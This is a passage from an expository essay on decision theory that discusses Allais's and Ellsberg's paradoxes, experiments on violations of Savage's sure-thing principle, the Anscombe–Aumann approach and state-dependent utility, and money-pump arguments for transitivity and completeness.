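The comparison with the car buyer assumes what Allais disputed. The buyer agrees that $93.85 is the same amount of money whatever else he spends that day, but someone who prefers Gambles 1 and 4 need not agree that the eleven tickets present the same choice twice. In the first choice, the other 89 tickets help make a fortune certain, while in the second they pay nothing. Savage described his reasoning as repeated use of the sure-thing principle, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that principle.

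Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, examined the formal structure of Savage's reasoning. The philosopher John Broome had criticized arguments that assume people can reason their way into meeting the requirements of rationality. Dietrich and colleagues think Savage's reasoning survives this criticism. Savage's reversal shows that P2 mattered more to him than his liking for Gamble 4, but not that he had been mistaken about what he wanted before he applied P2.

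Savage accepted that anyone who deliberated thoroughly and kept both preferences would have to abandon or modify the principle, so it would be unfair to call his own reversal mere loyalty to his theory. He added that Daniel Bernoulli had replaced average winnings with average utility under similar pressure.

There is also a way to keep both preferences and the formula. Savage let a consequence include anything the person cares about, so getting nothing after turning down a certain fortune could be worse than simply getting nothing. Suppose $500,000 has a utility of 0.9 and this disappointment lowers her utility by d. She then prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 if

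0.9 > 0.1 + 0.89 × 0.9 − 0.01d,

which holds whenever d is more than 0.1. She also prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because 0.1 is more than 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.099.

Savage knew that this kind of defense could go too far. He imagined a flier who risks his life in a stunt, apparently for nothing. If the flier needs to convince his colleagues of his courage, the stunt is advertising, and the theory can easily account for it. If he needs to prove his courage to himself, the explanation is less convincing. If we can always add another motive, any behavior fits the theory, which then no longer predicts or recommends anything. In Allais's case, disappointment is a real feeling that people mention, so the defense seems reasonable for anyone who would in fact feel it, but not for someone who says she simply values certainty.

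### Ellsberg's urns

Allais's gambles have known probabilities, but Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, used bets whose probabilities people don't know. Someone will draw one ball at random from an urn of 90. Thirty of the balls are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red (30) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
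| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Ellsberg found that people very often prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow. In other words, they would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet *against* red than against black. If their preferences came from probabilities, we would have

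P(red) > P(black) and P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

P(yellow) cancels from the second inequality, which leaves P(black) > P(red) and contradicts the first. Because each bet pays either $100 or nothing, no probabilities fit these preferences, whatever the utilities of the two outcomes are. Allais's gambles differ in that the probabilities are given and no utilities fit the choices. The two bets in each pair pay the same amount if yellow is drawn, so these preferences violate P2. A smaller group has the opposite preferences in both choices, which also violates P2.

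The obvious explanation for the usual pattern is that people choose the bets whose chances they know. Ellsberg called the information behind a probability judgment *ambiguous* when it is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. He suggested that people facing ambiguity choose as if the worst possibilities were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. Later economists developed this idea into theories in which people hold several priors.

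Ellsberg's other example has two urns. One holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and the other holds 50 of each. Most people don't care which color they bet on within either urn. But they would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and they feel the same about black. The probabilities of red and black must add up to 1 in each urn, so they can't both be higher in the known urn. Ellsberg found that letting people see a small sample from the unknown urn, such as two red balls and two black ones, made them somewhat less reluctant to bet on it. He later noticed that this was nearly Knight's urn, and that people did not bet on it as Knight had expected.

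To connect this example with the postulates, Ellsberg imagined marking each ball with the number of its urn and pouring all 200 together. Suppose a woman prefers a bet on "known red" to a bet on "unknown red", and doesn't care which color she bets on within either group.

- By P2, we can add "unknown black" to both bets. So she prefers "known red or unknown black" to "unknown red or unknown black".
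- She also prefers "known black" to "unknown black". By P2, we can add "known red" to both, so she prefers "known red or known black" to "known red or unknown black".
- By transitivity, she prefers a bet on any ball from the known urn to a bet on any ball from the unknown urn. But each bet wins on exactly 100 of the 200 balls, and she has no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Who kept these choices

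Ellsberg tried his bets on colleagues and on audiences at his talks, with no money at stake, and urged them to take their time. He thought hypothetical questions suited his purpose because he wanted considered preferences rather than quick reactions. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson said they would not violate the postulates. The economist Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, tended to violate them, felt guilty, and went back to his analysis. According to Ellsberg, a number of sophisticated and reasonable people reconsidered the choices that violated the postulates and decided to keep those choices. Savage was among them when Ellsberg last tested him, and Ellsberg wrote that he had been reluctant to test Savage again.

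This evidence consists of anecdotes about a few experts, and Ellsberg gave no counts. It refutes the claim that nobody who understood P2 would knowingly violate it, but it can't show how common such violations are. Savage never published a full answer. In letters that Zappia discusses, he told de Finetti in 1962 that there might be "a grain of truth" in Ellsberg's point, and in 1963 he told the economist William Fellner that his own assumptions might be unsatisfactory. He did not know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic ones.

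Raiffa did publish an answer, which uses a fair coin. Someone with the usual preferences can choose between two plans:

| | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: bet on red if heads, on black or yellow if tails | wins on heads | wins on tails | wins on tails |
| Plan B: bet on black if heads, on red or yellow if tails | wins on tails | wins on heads | wins on tails |

Plan A gives her the bet she prefers whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it seems she should prefer Plan A. But whatever color the ball is, each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin. Both plans therefore have an even chance of winning, and it is hard to see why anyone would pay to have one instead of the other.

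Ellsberg replied that either Raiffa had changed the problem or the preference Raiffa found compelling was not compelling. The first reply has some merit. Each bet in Plan B is ambiguous on its own, but the coin cancels the ambiguity, so a person who dislikes ambiguity can dislike each bet without objecting to the plan. She must then reject the businessman's reasoning about the election even when the uncertain event is the toss of a fair coin. This is a real drawback, since many people find the reasoning most convincing in such cases.

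### Fifty investments in three states

Two pairs of bets can reveal that someone violates P2, but not by how much, or whether her choices have other problems. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested expected utility as a whole, using data on 154 people that Ahn and other economists had published in 2014. Each person made 50 decisions. In each one, she divided a budget among three accounts, each of which paid out in a different one of three states. One state had a known probability of one-third, and the other two shared the remaining two-thirds in an unknown proportion, like Ellsberg's black and yellow balls. The prices of the accounts changed at random between decisions, and the experimenters paid each person for one decision chosen at random.

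A person who dislikes ambiguity can put equal amounts in the two accounts with unknown probabilities, so that she receives the same amount whichever of the two pays out. If one of these accounts is cheaper than the other, she gives up some expected return by doing this.

The test uses *revealed preference*. If a person buys one portfolio when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other would have cost less, she strictly prefers the first, because she could have bought the other and had money left to spend. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out any cycle of these comparisons that contains a strict one. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP exactly when they maximize some continuous utility function that rises with each payoff. This function ranks whole portfolios and need not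 be an expected utility.

Here is a violation with only two accounts, X and Y, and a budget of $40 in each round.

| | Price of X | Price of Y | She buys | Cost | Cost of her other choice at these prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | $1 | $2 | 10 X and 15 Y | $40 | $35 |
| Round 2 | $2 | $1 | 15 X and 10 Y | $40 | $35 |

In each round she could have bought her choice from the other round and kept $5, so she reveals a strict preference for each portfolio over the other. The *critical cost-efficiency index* measures how serious this contradiction is. It is the largest fraction by which we can multiply all her budgets to make the contradiction disappear. With $35 in each round, she could just afford the other portfolio, so neither preference would be strict. Her index is 35/40 = 0.875, so she wasted up to 12.5 percent of her budget by choosing inconsistently.

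Dembo and colleagues calculated this index for a series of increasingly strict requirements. The loosest is GARP. The next also rules out portfolios that are plainly inferior given the known probabilities, but lets a person act as if the other two probabilities varied from one choice to the next. It is consistent with every standard theory with several priors. A stricter requirement gives each state a probability of one-third and rules out portfolios that are inferior given those probabilities. For example, a person shouldn't buy more of the more expensive of two accounts that are equally likely to pay out, because swapping the two amounts would give her the same chances of the same payoffs for less money. The strictest requirement is that she maximize expected utility with those probabilities.

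Only 20 of the 154 people (13 percent) satisfied GARP perfectly, and nobody's choices fitted expected utility perfectly. But one careless choice in 50 can spoil a perfect score, so how close people came is more informative. The median person wasted at most 3.6 percent of her budget by the standard of GARP. The table shows the share of people who scored above each level on the stricter requirements.

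| Requirement | Perfect | Above 0.95 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several priors allowed | 0.6% | 38.3% | 68.2% | 83.1% |
| One prior, with equal probabilities | 0% | 22.1% | 44.8% | 66.2% |
| Expected utility with that prior | 0% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 53.9% |

Most people behaved almost as if they had a consistent ranking of portfolios, but fewer than three in ten came within 10 percent of expected utility. One man put nearly equal amounts in the two uncertain accounts in almost every round. His choices were nearly consistent, scoring 0.943 on GARP and 0.928 with several priors allowed, but they fitted Savage's expected utility poorly, scoring only 0.660. No other single prior fitted noticeably better on average, so the assumption of equal probabilities doesn't explain the low scores.

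Dembo and colleagues compared these results with those of 168 people who had faced the same task but knew that all three states were equally likely. The scores for GARP and for expected utility had nearly the same distribution in both groups, so people who didn't know the probabilities were about as good at maximizing expected utility as people who did.

This supports Savage's equal treatment of the two kinds of uncertainty less than it may seem to, because people departed from expected utility in different ways under each. When people knew the probabilities, most of the departure came from inconsistent or plainly inferior choices, which no standard theory can explain. When they didn't, theories with several priors could account for more than half of the departure in 80 of the 154 people. Because a looser requirement always fits better, the researchers also simulated people who made random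 errors around a single prior. Allowing several priors improved the fit more for the real people than for the simulated ones, which suggests that many of the real people did dislike ambiguity.

Everyone who violated GARP had at least one direct contradiction between two rounds, like the one in the example. A person who always picks the best portfolio from a complete ranking can't contradict herself this way, even if the ranking contains circles, so Dembo and colleagues attribute these contradictions to incomplete preferences. However, a person with a complete ranking could also contradict herself if she was tired or if her tastes shifted during the session.

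### Asking people to think again

None of the people in the portfolio experiment saw the postulates or learned that their choices conflicted, so we can't tell whether they would defend those choices. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, a 2026 working paper, describes two ways to find out. Experimenters can explain an axiom in general terms and ask people whether they want to follow it, or they can give people arguments about particular choices.

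In 1968 the decision theorist Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives problems like Allais's and Ellsberg's and discussed their answers with them. Many who had violated the postulates came to see this as a mistake, though an interviewer can easily push people toward the answer he seems to want. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead. They gave 29 people a problem like Allais's, showed each person an argument for the choices they had not made, and asked them to choose again. Violating P2 was still the most common response, but the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

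Economists at the University of Osnabrück have since repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. In their lottery, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same prize whichever gamble a person chose. People who violated P2 then read an argument for Savage's position, and those who respected it read one for Allais's.

| | Respected P2 after the argument | Violated P2 after the argument | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
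| Respected P2 at first | 54 | 33 | 87 |
| Violated P2 at first | 32 | 28 | 60 |

The number of violations only rose from 60 to 61, but their direction changed. At first, people violated P2 about equally often in Allais's direction and in the opposite one, which has no obvious rationale. Afterward, 50 people had Allais's pattern and only 11 the opposite one. The researchers concluded that Allais was right to call his pattern reasonable.

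Savage's argument did better than this conclusion suggests. It persuaded 32 of the 60 people who read it (53 percent), while Allais's persuaded 31 of 87 (36 percent). The numbers of converts were nearly equal because more people had started on Savage's side. But half of Savage's 32 converts had started with the reverse of Allais's pattern, which nobody defends. The other 16 gave up Allais's pattern for Savage's, about half as many as switched from Savage's to Allais's.

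Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used the more abstract method and got results closer to what Savage expected. They paid people to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, had them choose between lotteries, then showed them any conflicts and let them revise. 83 percent wanted to follow the sure-thing principle, and three-quarters of those then violated it. When they saw the conflict, 34 percent changed their choices and 16 percent dropped the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as evidence that most violations are mistakes.

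Their participants were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the axiom as to give it up, but half did neither. Some of that half may not have cared enough to resolve the conflict, and others may have wanted to keep both the axiom and the choices that violated it. The method also favors the axiom, since a general principle can sound obvious until people hear the case against it. The Osnabrück method presents that case, but anyone who then keeps their choices may have misunderstood the argument.

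The psychologist Jonathan Baron thinks that experimental results should not affect what counts as rational. If we adjusted the standard whenever people failed to meet it, we could no longer use it to identify their biases. This is a good reason not to decide what is rational by majority vote, and an argument that persuades 53 percent of its readers may still be a bad one. But Savage offered P2 as a maxim for people who accept it on reflection, and the experiments suggest that although many people do, a substantial minority do not.

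## Anscombe and Aumann's shorter route, and values that depend on the state

Savage's proof is long largely because he refused to assume any probabilities at the start. In *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963), the statistician Frank Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann took the odds of a roulette wheel as given and used them to measure a person's opinion about a horse race. Their proof is much shorter than Savage's and works even when there are only two states. It also makes it easier to see a weakness of both theorems, that the probability they derive may not be what the person believes.

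### A wheel to measure a race

Anscombe and Aumann took objective probabilities to be physical, as Bastianello and Vergopoulos recount in *About Subjective Probability* (2023). We can estimate a roulette wheel's odds from repeated spins, but a particular horse race happens only once.

A *roulette lottery* is a gamble with known odds. A *horse lottery* is an act whose consequences are roulette lotteries. For example, an act might give a bettor a 60 percent chance of $100 if horse 1 wins, a 20 percent chance of $100 if horse 2 wins, and nothing if horse 3 wins.

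Suppose she finds "$100 if horse 1 wins" exactly as good as a 40 percent chance of $100 on the wheel. Anscombe and Aumann define her probability for horse 1 as 0.4. We can measure p₂ and p₃ for the other two horses in the same way, but we still need a reason why the three numbers should add up to 1.

Suppose the wheel picks one of the three $100 tickets for her, each with a one-in-three chance. If it spins before the race, she gets a ticket as good as a p₁, p₂ or p₃ chance of $100, so her overall chance is as good as (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/3. If it spins after the race, one of the three tickets has already won, so she has a one-third chance of $100 whichever horse won. If she doesn't care whether the wheel spins before or after the race, the two chances must be equal, so p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1.

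Anscombe and Aumann stated this indifference to order as a separate assumption. They used two preference relations, one over roulette lotteries with ordinary prizes and one over roulette lotteries with horse lotteries as prizes. Peter Fishburn's 1970 version, now standard, uses a single relation. Ferreira (1972), in *On Subjective Probability and Expected Utilities*, considered Fishburn's version more elegant but thought the original better showed how the subjective probabilities arise.

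Fishburn defined a mixture of acts state by state: in state s, αf + (1 − α)h gives the lottery αf(s) + (1 − α)h(s). The wheel therefore always spins after the race. He needed five axioms. Ordering, continuity and independence are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, with acts in place of lotteries. Independence, for example, now requires that f ≽ g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h ≽ αg + (1 − α)h, for every act h and every α above zero and up to 1. The other two are:

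- *Monotonicity*: if she likes the lottery f(s) at least as much as g(s) for every state s, then f ≽ g.
- *Non-triviality*: she strictly prefers some act to another.

A person satisfies these axioms exactly when she ranks acts by Σ P(s)u(f(s)), where u(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery she gets in state s and u isn't constant. P is unique, and only the zero and unit of u are arbitrary.

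### The proof for three horses

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that, under the first three axioms, we can assign each act f a number U(f) so that a mixture's number is the weighted average of its parts' numbers. The rest of the proof splits U(f) into one part for each state and then finds the probabilities in those parts. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* sets out these steps for any finite number of states.

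Choose any act h as a baseline and set U(h) = 0. Let f₁ be the act that gives what f gives if horse 1 wins and what h gives otherwise, and define f₂ and f₃ in the same way for the other horses. Now mix f₁, f₂ and f₃ with equal chances. Whichever horse wins, she has one chance in three of getting f's lottery and two chances in three of getting h's. So this mixture is the same act as ⅓f + ⅔h, and

⅓U(f₁) + ⅓U(f₂) + ⅓U(f₃) = ⅓U(f) + ⅔U(h).

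Since U(h) is zero, U(f) = U(f₁) + U(f₂) + U(f₃). The value of an act is therefore the sum of one expected utility for each state, though the utility function may differ from state to state.

Monotonicity requires her to rank roulette lotteries the same way whichever horse wins, leaving aside null events. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero and their unit. So, apart from constants that don't affect any choice, the three contributions are b₁u, b₂u and b₃u, with a single function u. If the weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ are 8, 7 and 5, we divide each by their total of 20 and get probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25.

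### Why economists adopted it, and what it assumes

The Anscombe–Aumann framework has become the most popular alternative to Savage's. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, suggests that this is because it works for finitely many states and has simpler proofs. For example, it covers the cook with one doubtful egg, a problem with only two states, which are too few for Savage's axioms. Mixtures also give theorists a convenient way to state new axioms. In 1989 the economist David Schmeidler weakened the independence axiom to describe people who dislike ambiguity, and many others have since built on the framework.

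Researchers are still extending Anscombe and Aumann's framework. In Duarte's version, acts lead to possible results of quantum measurements, and the person need not be able to compare every two acts. This drops completeness, which Aumann called "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Duarte represents such a person by a family of pairs, each consisting of a probability over the states and a quantum state. She likes act f at least as much as act g when f ranks at least as high as g under every pair.

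The drawback of the simpler proof is that it starts from objective probabilities. Most people accept the odds of a roulette wheel, so this matters little if the aim is to measure opinions about horses, but it matters more if the aim is to show that a rational person must have probabilities at all. De Finetti did not believe in objective probabilities, and for someone like him the odds of the wheel are opinions that the bettor already holds. On that view, the theorem extends her probabilities from the wheel to the race but doesn't explain why she has any.

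Independence also requires more here than it does for lotteries alone. Someone with Ellsberg's usual preferences prefers each bet in Raiffa's Plan A to the corresponding bet in Plan B, yet the two plans are equally good if the coin is tossed after the draw. She therefore violates independence, and her reasons for resisting Raiffa's argument are also reasons to reject the axiom.

### Two sets of beliefs behind the same choices

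We turned the weights 8, 7 and 5 into probabilities by dividing each by their total. But a state can have a large weight because she thinks it is likely or because prizes matter more to her there, and when we divide, we count both as probability.

Suppose Ann thinks two states equally likely and has the same utility function u in both. Beth gives the states probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Any prize worth u to Ann is worth 0.75u to Beth in state 1 and 1.5u in state 2.

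| Act, with Ann's utility in each state | Ann's expected utility | Beth's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| f: 12 in state 1, 4 in state 2 | ½ × 12 + ½ × 4 = 8 | ⅔ × 9 + ⅓ × 6 = 8 |
| g: 2 in state 1, 10 in state 2 | ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 6 | ⅔ × 1.5 + ⅓ × 15 = 6 |

They agree about every other act too, because ⅔ × 0.75 and ⅓ × 1.5 both equal ½. An observer therefore could not work out which of them is Ann from their choices between acts.

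Nothing is special about these numbers. We can multiply the probability of each state by any positive number, divide the utilities there by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The ranking of acts stays the same. The economist Edi Karni has often pointed this out, according to Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*

So the probability in Savage's theorem, or in Anscombe and Aumann's, is unique only if we assume that each consequence has the same utility in every state. The axioms don't guarantee this. They ensure only that *some* utility function with this property fits a person's choices. Beth satisfies the axioms as well as Ann does, but her actual utilities vary with the state. Savage had come across the same arithmetic in small worlds, where inflation changed what $1,000 was worth.

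### The man whose wife may die

Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, raised the problem using the example of a man whose wife must undergo a dangerous operation. Baccelli calls him Mr. Smith and makes him a surgeon who knows the procedure. His wife wants his honest opinion of her chances before she decides whether to have the operation, so she asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets.

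If she lives, $x has a utility of x for Mr. Smith. Baccelli considers four ways in which her death might change this.

| If she dies | Utility of $x then | His probability that she lives | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| He becomes cautious | √x | 1/2 | no consistent ranking of events |
| He renounces worldly goods | −x | 2/3 | her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Nothing matters to him | the same for every x | 1/2 | she is certain to live |
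| He enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | 1/2 | she has a 2/3 chance of living |

The cautious husband violates P4, the postulate that the size of the prize shouldn't affect which event a person bets on. Suppose he can bet either on his wife's death or on an event of probability 1/10 that can happen only if she lives. For a $100 prize he prefers the second bet, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than ½ × √100 = 5. For $9 he prefers to bet on her death, because ½ × √9 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The husband who renounces worldly goods satisfies P4 but violates P3, because his ranking of sums of money reverses if she dies.

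In both cases the decision theorist can at least see that something is wrong. But the other two husbands satisfy all of Savage's postulates. The decision theorist would tell Mrs. Smith that her husband thinks she is certain to live, or twice as likely to live as to die, when he actually thinks her chances are even. She might agree to the operation because of that mistake.

Savage answered Aumann much as he had dealt with the bathing suit and the tennis racket, by redescribing the consequences. "$50 and my wife is alive" is one consequence and "$50 and my wife is dead" is another, and Mr. Smith may value them differently. This is a sensible description of what is at stake for him. But as with the swim in the desert, Savage's theory then requires an impossible constant act, which gives "$50 and my wife is alive" even when the operation kills her. Baccelli objects to such acts, and also to a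 rule that eliminates every case of state-dependent utility by redescribing the consequences. Economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health, which causes them no trouble because they aren't trying to infer beliefs.

### Drèze's archer

The economist Jacques Drèze, who published the letters in 1987 as appendices to his own work on the problem, had proposed a different remedy in 1961. He considered people who can influence the events they bet on. An archer who will get $100 for missing a target may miss on purpose, so we learn little about his skill from his eagerness to take the bet. Such influence makes bets harder to interpret, but Drèze saw that it could also supply the missing information.

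Suppose we pay the archer different amounts for a hit and a miss, and adjust the amounts until he no longer tries for either. If this happens at $50 for a hit and $100 for a miss, then a hit with $50 and a miss with $100 must be equally good to him. Ordinary bets never let us compare utilities in different states. With enough of these comparisons, we can separate how much money matters to him after a hit or a miss from how likely he thinks each is.

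Drèze therefore needs choices by someone who can affect the outcome, and he can't assume that the order of events doesn't matter. If a coin will decide whether a hit or a miss wins the prize, the archer wants to see the coin land before he shoots. This remedy doesn't work in the case of Mrs. Smith, because her husband can't influence whether she survives.

### Karni and Schmeidler's hypothetical lotteries

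Karni and Schmeidler instead ask Mr. Smith to rank lotteries with stated probabilities. Each outcome combines his wife's fate with a sum of money. Because the probabilities are given, his ranking depends only on his values.

Assign 0 to "she dies and I get nothing" and 1 to "she lives and I get $1 million". Suppose he makes two judgments:

- "She lives and I get nothing" is as good as a 98 percent chance of the best outcome and a 2 percent chance of the worst, so it has a utility of 0.98.
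- "She dies and I get $1 million" is as good as a 1 percent chance of the best outcome and a 99 percent chance of the worst, so it has a utility of 0.01.

The money therefore adds 0.02 if she lives and 0.01 if she dies. Now we turn to his actual bets. Suppose he finds $1 million if she dies exactly as good as a ticket that gives him half a chance of $1 million if she lives. Anscombe and Aumann's method would take this to mean that he thinks her survival twice as likely as her death. With the new utilities, we have

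P(dies) × 0.01 = P(lives) × ½ × 0.02,

so he thinks her chances are even.

This works only if his hypothetical and actual preferences about money agree once her fate is settled. The method can also be used to tell whether an event is null because he thinks it impossible or because nothing would matter to him if it happened, but in the second case it doesn't determine the event's probability.

The extra data can't come from observed choices, because nobody can offer Mr. Smith a choice between his wife's certain survival and her certain death. His rankings have to come from what he says, and if we are relying on his word, we could simply ask him how likely she is to live. Baccelli replies that the method still gets part of its evidence from bets, which ties the result to beliefs he is ready to act on. That is some advantage, but a person who would distort his answer to the simple question could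 distort his answers to the hypothetical ones too.

### Beliefs, or a description of choices

Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices, at least when the person can't influence the events. This is hard to dispute in cases like Ann and Beth, because their choices are identical. For the cautious husband and the one who renounces worldly goods, Baccelli gives a weaker reason, which is that no known theorem recovers beliefs from choices when both kinds of change occur together.

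By itself, the theorem is therefore a convenient description of choices. The HET Website calls the step from its numbers to the person's beliefs "something of a leap". Without a further assumption about utility, her choices show only that she gives some positive probability to every event that isn't null. That assumption is reasonable for a small bet on a horse she has no feelings about, but much less so for events that change people's lives, which are often the ones we most want an expert's opinion on.

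How much this matters depends on what the probabilities are for. A person who wants to make consistent choices can use either Ann's numbers or Beth's, as long as she doesn't combine one's probabilities with the other's utilities. Someone who only wants to predict her choices can often use the product of probability and utility in each state without separating the two, as some theorists do. But Mrs. Smith needs her husband's probability by itself, and so do economists whose models assume that several people share the same beliefs.

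## Money pumps and consistent planning as defences of the axioms

Savage's theorem shows what follows from his postulates, but his main reason for obeying them was that he felt uncomfortable when he caught himself breaking one. Someone who feels no discomfort needs another reason. Since the 1950s, philosophers and economists have tried to provide one by describing series of choices in which a person who violates an axiom pays for something she could have had for free, or abandons the plan she thought best. Most of these arguments use lotteries with known probabilities, so they defend von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms directly and Savage's by analogy, with independence in place of P2.

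### Three jobs and a fee

In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) imagined a Mr. S., who can be a full professor for $5,000 a year, an associate professor for $5,500 or an assistant professor for $6,000. He prefers full to associate professor because the prestige is worth more to him than $500, and associate to assistant professor for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full professor, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title. The head of the department knows these preferences and offers him a series of swaps at $25 each.

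| Swap | Mr. S. gives up | He gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | assistant professorship | associate professorship | $25 |
| 2 | associate professorship | full professorship | $50 |
| 3 | full professorship | assistant professorship | $75 |

Mr. S. now has the job he started with and $75 less, and the department head can begin again. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this the first money-pump example, but doubts that Davidson and colleagues meant to show that Mr. S. would lose money. They may only have wanted to show that whichever job he takes, he will prefer another.

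The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person who sees the trades coming can stop in time. Suppose Mr. S. knows that the head will make these three offers and will stop if he refuses one. He can reason backward from the last offer, a method called *backward induction*. He would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would return him to the assistant professorship. He would rather stay an associate professor, so he will refuse the second swap. The first swap is therefore worth accepting, because it gets him a job he prefers to his original one for $25.

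Gustafsson answers with a money pump that works on people who reason this way. In this version, Mr. S. starts as a full professor, and the department head demands his fee first.

| Offer | If he accepts | What he expects if he refuses | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: become an assistant professor | assistant professor | full professor | accept |
| Second: become an associate professor | associate professor | assistant professor | accept |
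| First: pay $25 to hear no more offers | full professor, $25 poorer | associate professor | pay |

The table runs backward, as his reasoning does. He pays $25 for a job he could have kept for nothing by refusing three times.

In an earlier design, the exploiter repeats any offer that Mr. S. rejects, making up to three offers. This pump also works on people with foresight, but it depends on what Mr. S. would do after a choice he considers irrational, when he might no longer trust himself to choose well. In the newer pump, every choice that his reasoning recommends ends the dealing, so he doesn't have to trust himself after a mistake.

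The argument still needs several assumptions:

- *Foresight*: he predicts his later choices and takes them into account.
- *Margin*: if he prefers one thing to another, there is some fee he would pay to get it.
- *Separability*: what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what he can still get.
- *No paying for what is free*: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for nothing.
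- *No luck*: preferences that would force him to be irrational in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, even if he never meets such a department head.

Mr. S. could try to escape by saying that "full professor, after paying for what I already had" is worse to him than merely being $25 poorer. Gustafsson replies that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. He thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been pumped. This resembles Savage's reply about the bathing suit and the tennis racket, and it has the same drawback, because the argument now depends partly on a judgment about which descriptions of the outcomes are allowed.

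Transitivity also rules out patterns that contain no circle of strict preferences. Suppose a woman is indifferent between one lump of sugar in her coffee and two, and between two and three, because she can't taste the difference. But she can taste that three is sweeter than one, and likes it better. If two lumps cost a cent and three cost two cents, she prefers one free lump to two for a cent, because they taste the same, and two for a cent to three for two cents for the same reason. She still prefers three for two cents to one free lump, so her strict preferences now form a circle and she can be money-pumped too.

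This step assumes that a cent always breaks a tie, which Gustafsson admits is a special case of transitivity. He offers another derivation that uses a dominance principle instead. Both derivations also assume completeness.

### Two careers she can't compare

The person who can't choose between becoming a surgeon and becoming a violinist, even when surgery pays $10 more, can lose that $10 in two swaps. She first swaps surgery with the extra $10 (A+) for the violin (B), and then swaps the violin for surgery without the extra $10 (A). She prefers A+ to A, but neither swap goes against her preferences, because she can't compare B with either.

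But nothing forces her to make the second swap. If she keeps B, the exploiter has only traded one career for another. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor scheme for making money, and constructs one meant to force her to pay. In it, she starts with surgery at full pay.

| Offer | If she accepts | What may happen if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | violin at $10 less | surgery at full pay | either |
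| Third | violin at full pay | violin at $10 less, or surgery at full pay | accept |
| Second | surgery at $20 less | violin at full pay | either |
| First | surgery at $10 less | surgery at $20 less, or violin at full pay | accept |

The argument now adds a rule of precaution, which says that she should not pass up an option if going on might leave her with something worse and can't leave her with anything better. At the third offer, refusing might leave her with the violin and $10 less, and she doesn't consider surgery better than the violin, so she accepts. She accepts the first offer for the same reason, and loses $10 she could have kept.

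She can avoid this with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. By the fourth offer she has turned down the violin at full pay, so she won't take it for $10 less. Since she knows this, refusing the third offer no longer carries any risk. She ends up with surgery or the violin, at full pay either way.

The policy also never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she has foresight. Suppose it forbade the better of two remaining options. That option would have to be worse than something she had turned down, and by transitivity the other option would be too. With foresight, she would have seen that everything ahead was worse than what she had, and would not have gone on.

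Gustafsson discusses a similar approach, on which a person sticks to her plan unless she prefers to depart from it. He grants in *Money-Pump Arguments* that this approach would block his argument if rationality required it, but he denies that it does. At the fourth offer, the violin at full pay is no longer available, and neither of the remaining jobs is better than the other. Her earlier refusal is a sunk cost, so she would make no mistake by taking either job.

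This shows at most that she *may* abandon her policy. To make her pay, Gustafsson also needs the rule of precaution to apply when she is certain that she will keep to her policy. He accepts this, because his argument for the rule makes no assumptions about what she believes. It is hard to see why she should guard against a choice she knows she won't make. I think the argument gives someone with incomplete preferences a good reason to plan ahead, but not to complete those preferences.

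In addition to the assumptions in the list above, except for margin, the argument for completeness requires the following:

- If a small pay cut leaves two careers incomparable, so does some small cut to the other one.
- Making both of the original swaps, from A+ to B and from B to A, is irrational.
- If a series of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then some choice in the series is irrational.
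- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the person will actually do later.

Davidson and colleagues defended completeness more modestly. They doubted that it makes sense to ask whether the *Venus de Milo* is better than *Don Giovanni*, and read the axiom as limiting the theory to sets of options that a person can compare. Savage can't adopt this reading, because his proof requires a ranking of every possible act.

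### Frieda changes her mind

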